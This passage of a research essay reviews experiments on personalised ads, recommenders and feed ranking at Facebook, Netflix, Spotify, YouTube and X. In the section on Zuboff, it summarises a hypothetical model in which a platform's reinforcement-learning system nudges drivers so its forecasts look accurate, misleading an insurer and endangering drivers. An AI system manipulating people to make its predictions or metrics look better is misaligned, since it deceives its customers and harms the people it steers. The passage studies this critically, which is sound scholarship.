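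Facebook didn't let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers used Likes as a substitute. In a database of users' Likes and personality questionnaire scores, people who liked "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverts, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. For a British beauty retailer, the researchers made some ads for introverted women and others for extraverted women, and showed both kinds to both audiences.

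In an ad campaign that reached 3.1 million people, women who saw ads that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw mismatched ads. The campaign led to only 390 purchases, 238 after matched ads and 152 after mismatched ones, so matching was associated with about 5 extra purchases per 100,000 people. Matching made no difference to clicks, so a system that learned only from clicks would have missed the difference in purchases.

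In the second campaign, for a crossword app, people were 1.31 times as likely to install the app after a matched ad. Nearly all of the increase came from people who prefer the familiar to the new. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience of likely introverts. Replacing the company's excitable text with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" raised the share of people reached who installed the game from 0.32 to 0.37 percent.

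Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software, which learns whom to show each ad, could have produced these differences. Suppose two ads are equally persuasive, and either one leads 2 percent of keen shoppers and 1 percent of other viewers to buy. If the software shows the first ad to an audience that is 80 percent keen shoppers, 1.8 percent of its viewers will buy. If it shows the second ad to equal numbers of both groups, 1.5 percent will buy. The first ad will look 20 percent more effective only because more of its viewers were keen shoppers.

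Later work confirmed that an ad platform can show competing ads to different kinds of people during an A/B test. Braun and Schwartz (2024) documented this during a live experiment and showed that it can make the worse ad look better. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025) examined 3,204 of Meta's lift tests and 181,890 of its A/B tests of ads. The lift tests compared similar groups of people, but the A/B tests did not, because Meta keeps choosing an audience for each ad while the test runs.

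In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues conceded that such software can threaten field studies in general but called it unlikely to explain their results. The beauty campaign supports them a little, since its four combinations of ad and audience each reached between 760,000 and 815,000 people, though groups of similar size can still contain different kinds of shopper. The crossword campaign looks like weaker evidence because its ad for people who like novelty reached 29,277 of them but only 8,926 people in the other audience.

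Matching probably helped somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain. None of the three campaigns had a group that saw no ad, so they can't show how many purchases the ads caused. They also don't show that ads can change a person's vote, which is presumably harder to influence than the choice of a crossword app.

### Facebook's loyalty prediction

*Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (The Intercept, April 2018) described a leaked document that seemed to show Facebook selling a more ambitious service, called "loyalty prediction". Facebook would search its two billion users for people "at risk" of leaving one brand for a competitor. The brand could then aim ads at them before they switched.

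The law professor Frank Pasquale worried about self-fulfilling prophecies. "Once they've made this prediction, they have a financial interest in making it true," he told The Intercept. The concern makes sense for a company that sells forecasts, but in this case the client was paying to prevent the predicted outcome. A carmaker that learns a driver is about to switch brands wants to keep that customer.

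The document is good evidence that Facebook offered advertisers predictions to guide where they intervened. It doesn't establish that the predictions were accurate or that the ads kept anyone loyal. Suppose Facebook predicts that 30 percent of a group will switch brands, the carmaker shows the whole group ads, and 20 percent switch. The ads may have worked, or the prediction may have been too high. To find out which, the carmaker would have to withhold the ads from a randomly chosen part of the group and compare the results.

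Predicting who will leave also does not identify who can be persuaded to stay. Some of the drivers most likely to switch will already have made up their minds, so loyalty prediction as The Intercept described it was closer to a response model than to an uplift model. Facebook said the article mischaracterised FBLearner Flow, the internal software that The Intercept had linked to the service. The company told MIT Technology Review that, like other platforms, it used machine learning "to show the right ad to the right person".

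### Whether profit moved from predicting behaviour to modifying it

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business and technology, argues that platforms turn records of people's behaviour into "prediction products" and sell them to advertisers, insurers and others. She argues that customers pay more for more certain predictions, which eventually leads companies to intervene, because the surest way to know what people will do is to "nudge, tune, herd, manipulate, and modify" their behaviour.

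Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, turn part of this theory into statistics. Their model is a deliberate form of the steering that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. The platform keeps its prediction, ŷ, and changes what the person does, y:

error = (y | do(B)) − ŷ

B is the platform's own behaviour, such as which notifications it sends, and do(B) means that the platform sets it deliberately. In the paper's invented example, a platform wants to sell an insurer predictions of how often drivers will use an app while driving. It predicts 6 times an hour for a driver who would otherwise have used the app 4 times. The platform then sends more notifications until the driver uses the app 5.8 times an hour. The error falls from 2 to 0.2, which persuades the insurer to buy the predictions, but the driver's extra app use makes the roads more dangerous.

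The insurer has also bought a bad product, since the predictions will be worse for drivers the platform doesn't push. Shmueli and Tafti suggest that reinforcement learning would suit this kind of deception, because it can try many small interventions and keep the ones that bring a person's behavior closer to the prediction. They say they offer no new evidence that any platform does this.

The model fits forecasts better than it fits advertising. Advertisers on Facebook mostly pay for impressions, clicks or purchases and don't receive a forecast for each person. If the software predicts that someone won't buy shoes, neither Facebook nor the shoe shop gains by making that come true. Advertising gives a platform a reason to increase purchases, which would sometimes make its users harder to predict. For example, an ad that raises someone's chance of buying from 2 to 6 percent makes their behaviour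 less certain.

Zuboff's broader claim, that platforms profit from changing behaviour, doesn't depend on this model. One objection is that it isn't new. Tim Hwang, then director of an AI ethics research initiative, told The Intercept that advertising had been about predicting behaviour for decades. His later book, *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), questions whether online ads work well enough to justify what advertisers pay, and compares the online ad market to the mortgage market before the 2008 crash. The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the platforms' sales pitch too seriously. He thinks much of what looks like persuasion is just finding people who were already interested, and that the platforms' real power comes from monopoly.

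The experiments mostly support the sceptics' view that the effect is small. eBay's regular customers would have bought anyway, and a median increase of 5 percent is far from controlling what people buy. But small effects can be very profitable. In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, a 5 percent rise in sales was enough for a 25 percent return. Zuboff is right that influence can be profitable, but much of the money seems to have come from advertisers who couldn't tell whether ads had caused purchases or just reached people who were already likely to buy.

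### When the system also writes the ad

In all these cases people wrote the ads, and the software chose who saw them. Meta has been automating the writing too. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. An earlier version had learned by imitating examples of good ads. For the new version, Meta's researchers trained a second model on records of how different texts had performed, so that it could score any text by the clicks it was likely to get. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write higher-scoring texts.

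Meta compared the two versions over ten weeks, with about 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers using the new version had a 6.7 percent higher click-through rate. The objective was the same as in the click models of the 2000s, but the system could now change the message as well as its position on the page.

This result is about clicks, so it has the weakness that eBay discovered. Some of the extra clicks may have come from people who would have bought anyway, and others from people who liked the wording but never bought. In Matz and colleagues' beauty campaign, the matched ads sold more without getting more clicks, so an ad-writing model trained on clicks could also miss the texts that persuade people to buy.

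*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Meta wanted, by the end of 2026, to let advertisers supply just a product image and a budget. Meta's software would then produce the pictures, video and text and decide who should see them. In 2025 Meta also introduced a setting called incremental attribution, which aims ads at the purchases they are predicted to cause. Together these would let one system control the message, the audience and the timing, and score it on the additional purchases its ads caused.

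How well such a system could learn to persuade depends on the same sample-size problem that advertisers face. Clicks are common enough to compare thousands of texts. To compare texts by the purchases they cause, Meta would need far more people for each comparison and would have to withhold ads from some of them. It can pool results across millions of advertisers, which no single advertiser can do. Even so, the software will probably learn about wording mainly from clicks and recorded purchases for some time, with occasional lift tests to correct it.

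## What experiments found about tastes and consumption

eBay found that most of the people who clicked its search ads would have come to the site anyway. Recommendations raise the same doubt. If someone watches the film at the top of their Netflix page, Netflix may have put it there because they were likely to watch it regardless. To learn what the recommendation caused, researchers have to estimate what the same person would have watched without it.

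### How Netflix separated taste from recommendation

A detailed estimate comes from Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. In their model, a user each day either watches one title or watches nothing. Every title has a score for that user:

score = tastes · traits + bonus

The first term multiplies two lists of numbers, one for the person's current tastes and one for the title. The software learns both from what people watch, because genre and cast predict viewing poorly. The bonus applies only if Netflix recommends the title that day. It depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large banner, among the top 25 recommendations or among the top 100. The chance that the user picks title j is:

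P(j) = e^(score of j) / (1 + Σ e^(score of k))

The sum covers every title, and the 1 stands for watching nothing.

Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them, so a simple comparison of viewers who did and didn't see a recommendation would confuse taste with the bonus a title gets from being recommended. To separate the two, the researchers used the random exploration built into Netflix's system, which sometimes shows different titles to people the system otherwise treats alike. They estimated the bonus from the difference in what those people watched. They fitted the model to about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025, with a catalogue of about 7,000 titles.

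They then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For each group, Netflix recommended more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. They measured where the lost viewing went. If the replaced titles lose 100 viewings and one documentary gains 5, that documentary's "diversion ratio" is 5 percent. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones, which is good evidence that it captures how people switch between titles.

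The researchers used the model to simulate what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender:

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older personalised method | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of every title's squared share of viewing, which rises when a few titles take more of the total. The older method, matrix factorization, was the state of the art in 2015. The researchers used a basic, untuned version, so a well-tuned one might lose less than 4 percent. But they think their estimates are probably too low, because people would come to trust a worse recommender less, which their model doesn't account for.

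Even with random recommendations, people would watch something on Netflix 84 percent as often as they do now. They could still search for a title, and the simulation leaves the row for unfinished films and series unchanged. By this estimate, the quality of the recommendations has a modest effect on whether people watch Netflix on a given day and a larger effect on what they watch.

None of the eight groups in the experiment received any of these replacements. But the furniture shop Wayfair did make such a comparison in a live trial, showing its usual recommendations to 95 percent of customers and popular products to the other 5 percent, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). Customers who got the usual recommendations searched and clicked more, and were more likely to buy something.

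### Selection, exposure and targeting

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people watch a title more often when Netflix recommends it to them. They compared the people who get the recommendation with an average user who doesn't, and split the gap between them into three parts. The numbers of viewers below are invented, but their proportions match the study's results:

| | Viewers per 10,000 people |
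|---|---|
| Average users, title not recommended | 10 |
| Average users, title recommended | 30 |
| Users Netflix would choose, title not recommended | 161 |
| Users Netflix would choose, title recommended | 304 |

The whole gap is 294 viewers (304 minus 10). Selection accounts for 151 of them, or 51.3 percent. These people were already more interested in the title and would have watched it without the recommendation. Exposure, the effect of showing the recommendation to average users, accounts for 20 viewers, or 6.8 percent. The same recommendation adds 143 viewers when Netflix shows it to the users it would choose. The difference between 143 and 20 is the effect of targeting, which accounts for the remaining 123 viewers, or 41.9 percent of the gap.

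A little under half of the viewing of a typical recommended title happens because Netflix recommended it. Most of this effect depends on recommending the title to the right people. Titles of middling popularity gain the most from this targeting. The biggest hits might appeal to nearly everyone, and the most obscure titles may appeal to too few people for Netflix to find those viewers.

Netflix's targeting can change what people watch without changing their tastes, by finding tastes they already have. In the model, a title in a given position gets the same bonus for everyone. Suppose that bonus roughly doubles a small chance of watching. Someone with a 0.1 percent chance gains 0.1 percentage points, while someone with a 2 percent chance gains almost 2, because they were already closer to choosing the title.

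The model updates a person's tastes after each title they watch, but the researchers were more interested in describing such changes than explaining them. If someone watches a sports documentary and then three more, the first may have given them a taste for sport, or they may already have had it.

Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. Netflix gains from a finding that its recommender is valuable, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis on its data. But the experiment could have contradicted the model, and the researchers avoid the most flattering conclusion. They decline to say how much users benefit, because that depends on why users watched more.

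Recommendations may influence what people watch by giving them information. People can't be certain they will enjoy a film until they have seen it, so a recommendation can make them aware of it or suggest that it will suit them. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) tested this on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, by randomising which films the site recommended and asking users what they expected of films. It found that one of the main ways recommendations influence people is by changing their beliefs about films. A viewer who comes to expect to enjoy a particular western may like westerns no more than before.

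### How a displayed rating changes people's answers

Other experiments measured what people say they like. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues showed people predicted ratings while they rated items. People moved their ratings towards the predictions whether or not these were accurate, but they could detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether predicted ratings change the ratings people give. In one, everyone watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it out of five. Some people first saw a made-up prediction, either 4.5 stars or 1.5 stars, with about 30 people in each group. The high-prediction group gave an average rating of 3.48 and the low-prediction group 2.78, compared with 3.22 for people who saw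 no prediction. When the researchers described the system as still being tested, the difference between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, so people were responding to how reliable the prediction seemed as well as to the number.

Some groups saw the prediction only after the episode had ended, and the effect was about the same. The prediction couldn't have changed how funny they found the episode while watching, so it must have affected how they judged it afterward or what they reported. The word "preferences" in the title may therefore overstate the finding, since the experiment measured ratings only immediately after viewing and didn't test whether the effect lasted.

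People's ratings also moved toward the predictions of a working recommender. When those predictions were 1.5 stars too high or too low, the ratings differed by about half a star. Accurate predictions made no difference. In a third experiment, with jokes, the effect grew steadily with the size of the distortion.

In both television experiments, a three-star difference in the prediction moved ratings by 0.5 to 0.7 stars, or about 0.2 stars per star of difference. This is enough to make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose it predicts 4 stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise rate 3. The viewer rates it 3.2, so the one-star error looks like 0.8. If the recommender learns from that rating and predicts 3.2 for similar viewers, they will rate the film 3.04, so the error soon disappears. This feedback loop would be more harmful if somebody kept inflating the predictions, a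 danger Cosley and colleagues point out.

*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) supports the basic effect. People heard songs after a recommender had signalled "like" or "dislike". They rated songs they disliked higher after a "like" signal, and songs they liked lower after a "dislike" signal. Greater trust in the system strengthened the effect of the "dislike" signals.

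But people do have some tastes before a website asks about them. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that MovieLens users predicted their own ratings of films they hadn't seen more accurately than recommenders did, so they evidently knew something about their tastes that the software had not learned. Ratings are also a noisy measure of taste, since the same person may rate the same film differently on another day.

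### What personalised podcasts did on Spotify

Netflix's current recommender spreads viewing across more titles than the alternatives, except random choice. Individual viewers don't necessarily watch a wider variety, because viewing can be varied overall even if each person watches only one genre, as long as the genres differ.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app showed a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 paying users who had never played or followed a podcast there. One group saw ten podcasts that a neural network chose for them, based mainly on their music listening. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

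Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed by 28.9 percent. The absolute change was small, from about 77 to 99 podcasts for every 1,000 users. The increase came from more people trying a podcast, while those who would have tried one anyway streamed slightly fewer.

To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s ln s

Here s is the share of a person's listening in each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, and someone who splits their time equally between two scores 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5 percent lower with personalised recommendations. That comparison isn't strictly causal, because personalisation also changed who listened, but the researchers estimated a similar drop among people who would have listened under either system. Differences between listeners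 grew by 6 percent.

The effects extended beyond the home page to parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, such as search and people's own libraries. Streams there rose by 10.5 percent and variety fell by 3.3 percent. Holtz and colleagues took this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the shelf disappeared once a user had played or followed a podcast, so someone who wanted another episode had to find it elsewhere.

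The researchers followed both groups for another two and a half months. The differences between them, including in what people sought out for themselves, shrank quickly and in some cases vanished. By then the two groups were seeing podcast recommendations about equally often. The researchers concluded that brief exposure to personalised recommendations had not changed long-term listening.

This follow-up is better evidence about taste than the changes during the trial, but it has limits. Two weeks is a short time to change anyone's taste, and afterwards the home page promoted podcasts much less, which left fewer chances for a difference to show. In late May, Spotify also gave everyone the personalised shelf, so some of the later convergence could have come from the control group catching up. Even so, if the trial had created a strong new taste, the difference between the groups should have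 been clearer.

### What would prove a lasting change in taste

The two-stage design that Google used to measure what people learned from its ads can also test for a lasting change in taste. Randomly chosen groups use recommenders A and B for a while, and then both see the same thing, C. If Y is the average behaviour of a group, the lasting effect is:

lasting effect = Y(A, then C) − Y(B, then C)

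This difference reflects a change in the people only if C is the same for both groups. That is hard to arrange because a recommender keeps data from the first stage, so it may still show the groups different items when both return to the same software. In the Chinese sleep campaign, for example, Luo and colleagues found more late-night viewing eight weeks later, but the two groups' feeds still contained different mixtures of videos. A cleaner test would use a fixed menu or reset the recommender to its state before the first stage.

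As with Google's ads, running an ordinary A/B test for longer is not enough to show that people have changed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which YouTube made recommendations more varied for over four months. This increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over time. In another long test, Facebook removed some quality measures, including those against clickbait, from the ranking of one group's feed. That group was more active after a month and less active after two years. In both tests the groups' feeds stayed different, so the results can't show whether the people had changed or were still reacting to what was on the screen.

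A difference may also last because people formed a habit, saved some favourites or discovered a taste they already had. According to *How do you know you won't like it* (2026), people often learn what they like only from experience, and what they learn depends on which things they encounter together. If a playlist always pairs jazz with slow songs, a listener who enjoys it can't tell whether they like jazz or slow music, and may keep choosing jazz when they actually like slow music. The pairing has changed their behaviour, although their underlying taste may be the same.

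Researchers could partly separate discovering a taste from changing one by including people who already know a genre well. Someone who has heard hundreds of jazz records has little left to discover about whether they like jazz. If months of jazz recommendations made such listeners fonder of it, and the difference persisted when they chose from a neutral menu, a change in taste would be a more likely explanation than discovery.

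Few studies come close to testing whether recommendations change people's tastes. Porcaro and Gómez (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, gave 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music, a genre they didn't particularly know or like, as part of a 12-week study that measured attitudes as well as clicks. Participants became more open to the genre, and some of their unconscious associations with it changed. But the study was small, and people willing to try unfamiliar music every day may be easier to win over than most. Because the listeners were new to the genre, the recommendations may also have helped them discover music that suited their existing tastes rather than changed those tastes.

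Netflix's much larger experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it measured which titles people watched while their recommendations differed.

Most platforms have little commercial reason to run the two-stage test, because a short experiment is usually enough to decide which version to launch. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They report that typical experiments last between three days and three months, and cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have been the same as the decision after two months.

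## What audits and experiments found about opinions and mood

Researchers have mostly used audits and experiments to study how feeds affect opinions and mood. In an audit, they record what a platform shows, often using bots, automated accounts that watch videos or load feeds as a person would. In an experiment, they change the feeds of randomly chosen people and survey them.

Audits that use bots can show that a feed is full of angry posts, but not whether those posts change anyone's opinions. Experiments can show that a different feed changes people, but usually only over days or weeks, so they can't measure the effect of using Facebook for fifteen years. An experiment on a few thousand people also can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. If a thousand voters stop seeing angry posts, politicians will keep writing them, because the posts still do well in everyone else's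 feed. The total influence of ranking could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect measured in any experiment.

### What YouTube recommends to partisan viewers

Early audits of YouTube used bots or people who followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking a recommended video, and found that the recommendations were politically slanted. Studies of real viewers found that they didn't watch more radical videos over time, and that their viewing of such videos closely matched what they read elsewhere. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that neither kind of study can measure what the recommender caused. Even if a bot that follows recommendations sees many far-right videos, a real person with the same history might have chosen more of them.

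The researchers therefore compared the two directly. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar or picking at random from the homepage. The comparison is:

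effect of the user's own choices = partisanship of the user's path − partisanship of the recommended path

Suppose the videos the real person watched average 0.16 on a scale where zero is the centre, and the recommended ones average 0.10. The person's own choices then account for the 0.06 difference, and following the recommendations would have made their viewing more moderate.

On average, the recommended paths were less partisan than the real ones. The gap was small for viewers of centrist news and grew with the number of far-right videos in a viewer's history. For the bot that chose the top sidebar video, twenty more far-right videos widened the gap by about 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation of the scores. In a second test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right recommendations had nearly vanished from the sidebar,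 but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube now pulls viewers towards the extremes, but it doesn't settle whether it did so earlier. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said the change cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent. Nobody outside the company can rebuild the old version to test it. The bots also went through months of viewing in two or three days. The viewing histories came from people who may have used YouTube's recommendations for years, so what the study counts as a person's own choices could reflect tastes that YouTube helped form.

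### Which politicians Twitter's feed favoured

Twitter had an advantage over outside auditors because it kept a random group of users on the old chronological feed when it introduced a ranked one in 2016. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' posts. For example, if a party's posts reach 15 of every 1,000 people with ranked feeds and 10 of every 1,000 with chronological ones, ranking has amplified them by 50 percent.

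The ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The study found no evidence that it favoured the far left or far right over moderates. The study doesn't show why the ranking had this effect or whether anybody's opinions changed.

### Turning off the ranking before the 2020 election

In 2020, academics working with Meta ran the best-known test of whether ranking changes opinions. From September 24 to December 23, they switched randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for more than 20,000 people on each platform.

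Switching people to a chronological feed greatly changed what they saw. According to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms in 2020* (2023), Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. It also contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. People spent less time on the platforms. The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. But after three months they found no significant change in polarisation or other key political attitudes.

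Critics later pointed out that Facebook had changed its ranking during the study, making temporary emergency changes after the November vote to limit false claims of voter fraud. People in the control group, who still had ranked feeds, therefore saw less misinformation than they normally would have. This could reverse a comparison between ranked and chronological feeds. Suppose untrustworthy posts normally make up 3 percent of a ranked feed and 2.5 percent of a chronological one, but the emergency changes lower the ranked feed's share to 2 percent. A trial during the emergency would suggest that ranking reduces misinformation, even though it would increase it under normal conditions.

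*Science*, where the study had appeared, published the criticism in 2024 with an editorial and a response from the original authors. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

The criticism applies most strongly to conclusions about misinformation. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the two groups held similar opinions even though their feeds still differed a lot. But it means the trial did not compare a chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary one for the full three months.

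### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided depending on a platform by building their own video site, which looked like YouTube, and controlling what it recommended. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they created "filter bubbles", in which people mostly get one side's views, and "rabbit holes", which lead to increasingly extreme videos. People watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their opinions, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab.

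The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect, so one evening of slanted videos is unlikely to change most people's politics. The result is much weaker evidence about the effect of a year of such evenings. It is also much weaker evidence about the few people who are unusually easy to persuade, because an average over thousands of people would hide a large change in a few of them.

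### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only hostile political posts, to test whether they cause affective polarisation, or dislike of people in the other party.

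The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and saw at least some political posts. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile. People used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Two control groups kept their usual feeds. "We didn't remove anything," one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern Global News. People could still reach the lowered posts if they scrolled far enough.

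In all, 1,256 people finished the study in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm):

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, surveyed after the study | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth, surveyed within the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
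| Anger, surveyed within the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, surveyed within the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

Each change is relative to a control group. The effects on warmth are real but imprecisely estimated. The 95 percent confidence interval for the group with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The two groups' effects were also nearly equal, although the first group should have changed about four times as much as the second if feelings changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts. The added posts may have been more persuasive because they agreed with the reader's own politics, or this mismatch may be due to chance.

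Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't mean that a week of re-ranking would undo three years of rising hostility. The researchers measured warmth the day after the study ended and don't know whether the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then, at least in people's reports of how they had felt while using social media that week.

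Most participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other party. It doesn't show that X's own ranking does this, because the researchers replaced part of that ranking with their own.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

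*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking without the company's help. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest had been using the ranked one.

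For people who started on the chronological feed, being assigned to the ranked one made a difference:

| Started on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Kept up or increased their use of X | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

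They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Neither party loyalty nor dislike of the other party changed measurably.

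For people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The estimated change on the index was 0.02, precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12. This part of the experiment had about three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

Switching the algorithm on can change opinions even if switching it off doesn't change them back, because the algorithm also affects which accounts a person follows. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts in a chronological feed. They switch to the ranked feed, which shows them posts by strangers, and they start following five political activists. If they later go back to the chronological feed, it will still include posts by those five activists.

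The data partly support this explanation. X's ranked feed showed people about 20 percent more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27 percent more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

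That evidence comes from fewer people, because only some participants let the researchers see whom they followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, the difference in how many followed any conservative account was about ten people in a group of 280. People who had chosen a chronological feed were also older and better educated than those who had kept the default, and may have wanted more control over what they saw. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences in personality could explain part of it.

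If they are right about followed accounts, the Facebook and Instagram trial was a poor test of whether ranking had ever changed people's politics, because nearly everyone in it had used ranked feeds before. The trial could show that three months without ranking didn't undo any earlier influence, but it couldn't rule out such influence.

The direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023, because it depends on what the ranking promoted, and a company can change that at any time. The experiment ran after Elon Musk bought the company but a year before he endorsed Trump. Twitter's own study had already found a tilt to the right under earlier management.

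### Angry posts that users didn't ask for

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether a ranked feed contains more hostility because people want it. They studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each post, including whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

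The posts selected by the ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Among political posts alone, the increase in anger was 0.75. People felt angrier after reading the selected posts and thought worse of their political opponents. They also felt slightly happier, so the ranking seems to have favoured strong emotion in general, although anger increased most.

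Overall, people wanted the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly more than recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site. Kleinberg and colleagues had described this gap between behaviour and reflection in theory, and these results are evidence of it in real feeds.

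Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked posts by what people said they wanted. They scored each of roughly twenty posts 1 if the person wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it, and kept the top ten. The posts in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed, and they made people feel happier.

Most of the reduction in hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. For example, suppose a Democrat's twenty posts include three in which Republicans insult Democrats and three in which Democrats insult Republicans. If the Democrat says no to the first three and yes to the others, the new feed has half as much hostility, but all the remaining hostility is aimed at Republicans. The new feed also didn't significantly improve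 how people felt about their opponents, compared with the engagement feed.

A small change to the method avoided much of this. Many posts had the same score, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they instead preferred the less hostile post, hostility towards the other side fell sharply without an increase in posts from the reader's own side. Still, the simulation drew from only about twenty posts, half of which came from the engagement ranking. A platform with thousands of posts available might be able to show people civil posts from the other side that they would be glad to read. People might also use the feed less, which the simulation couldn't measure.

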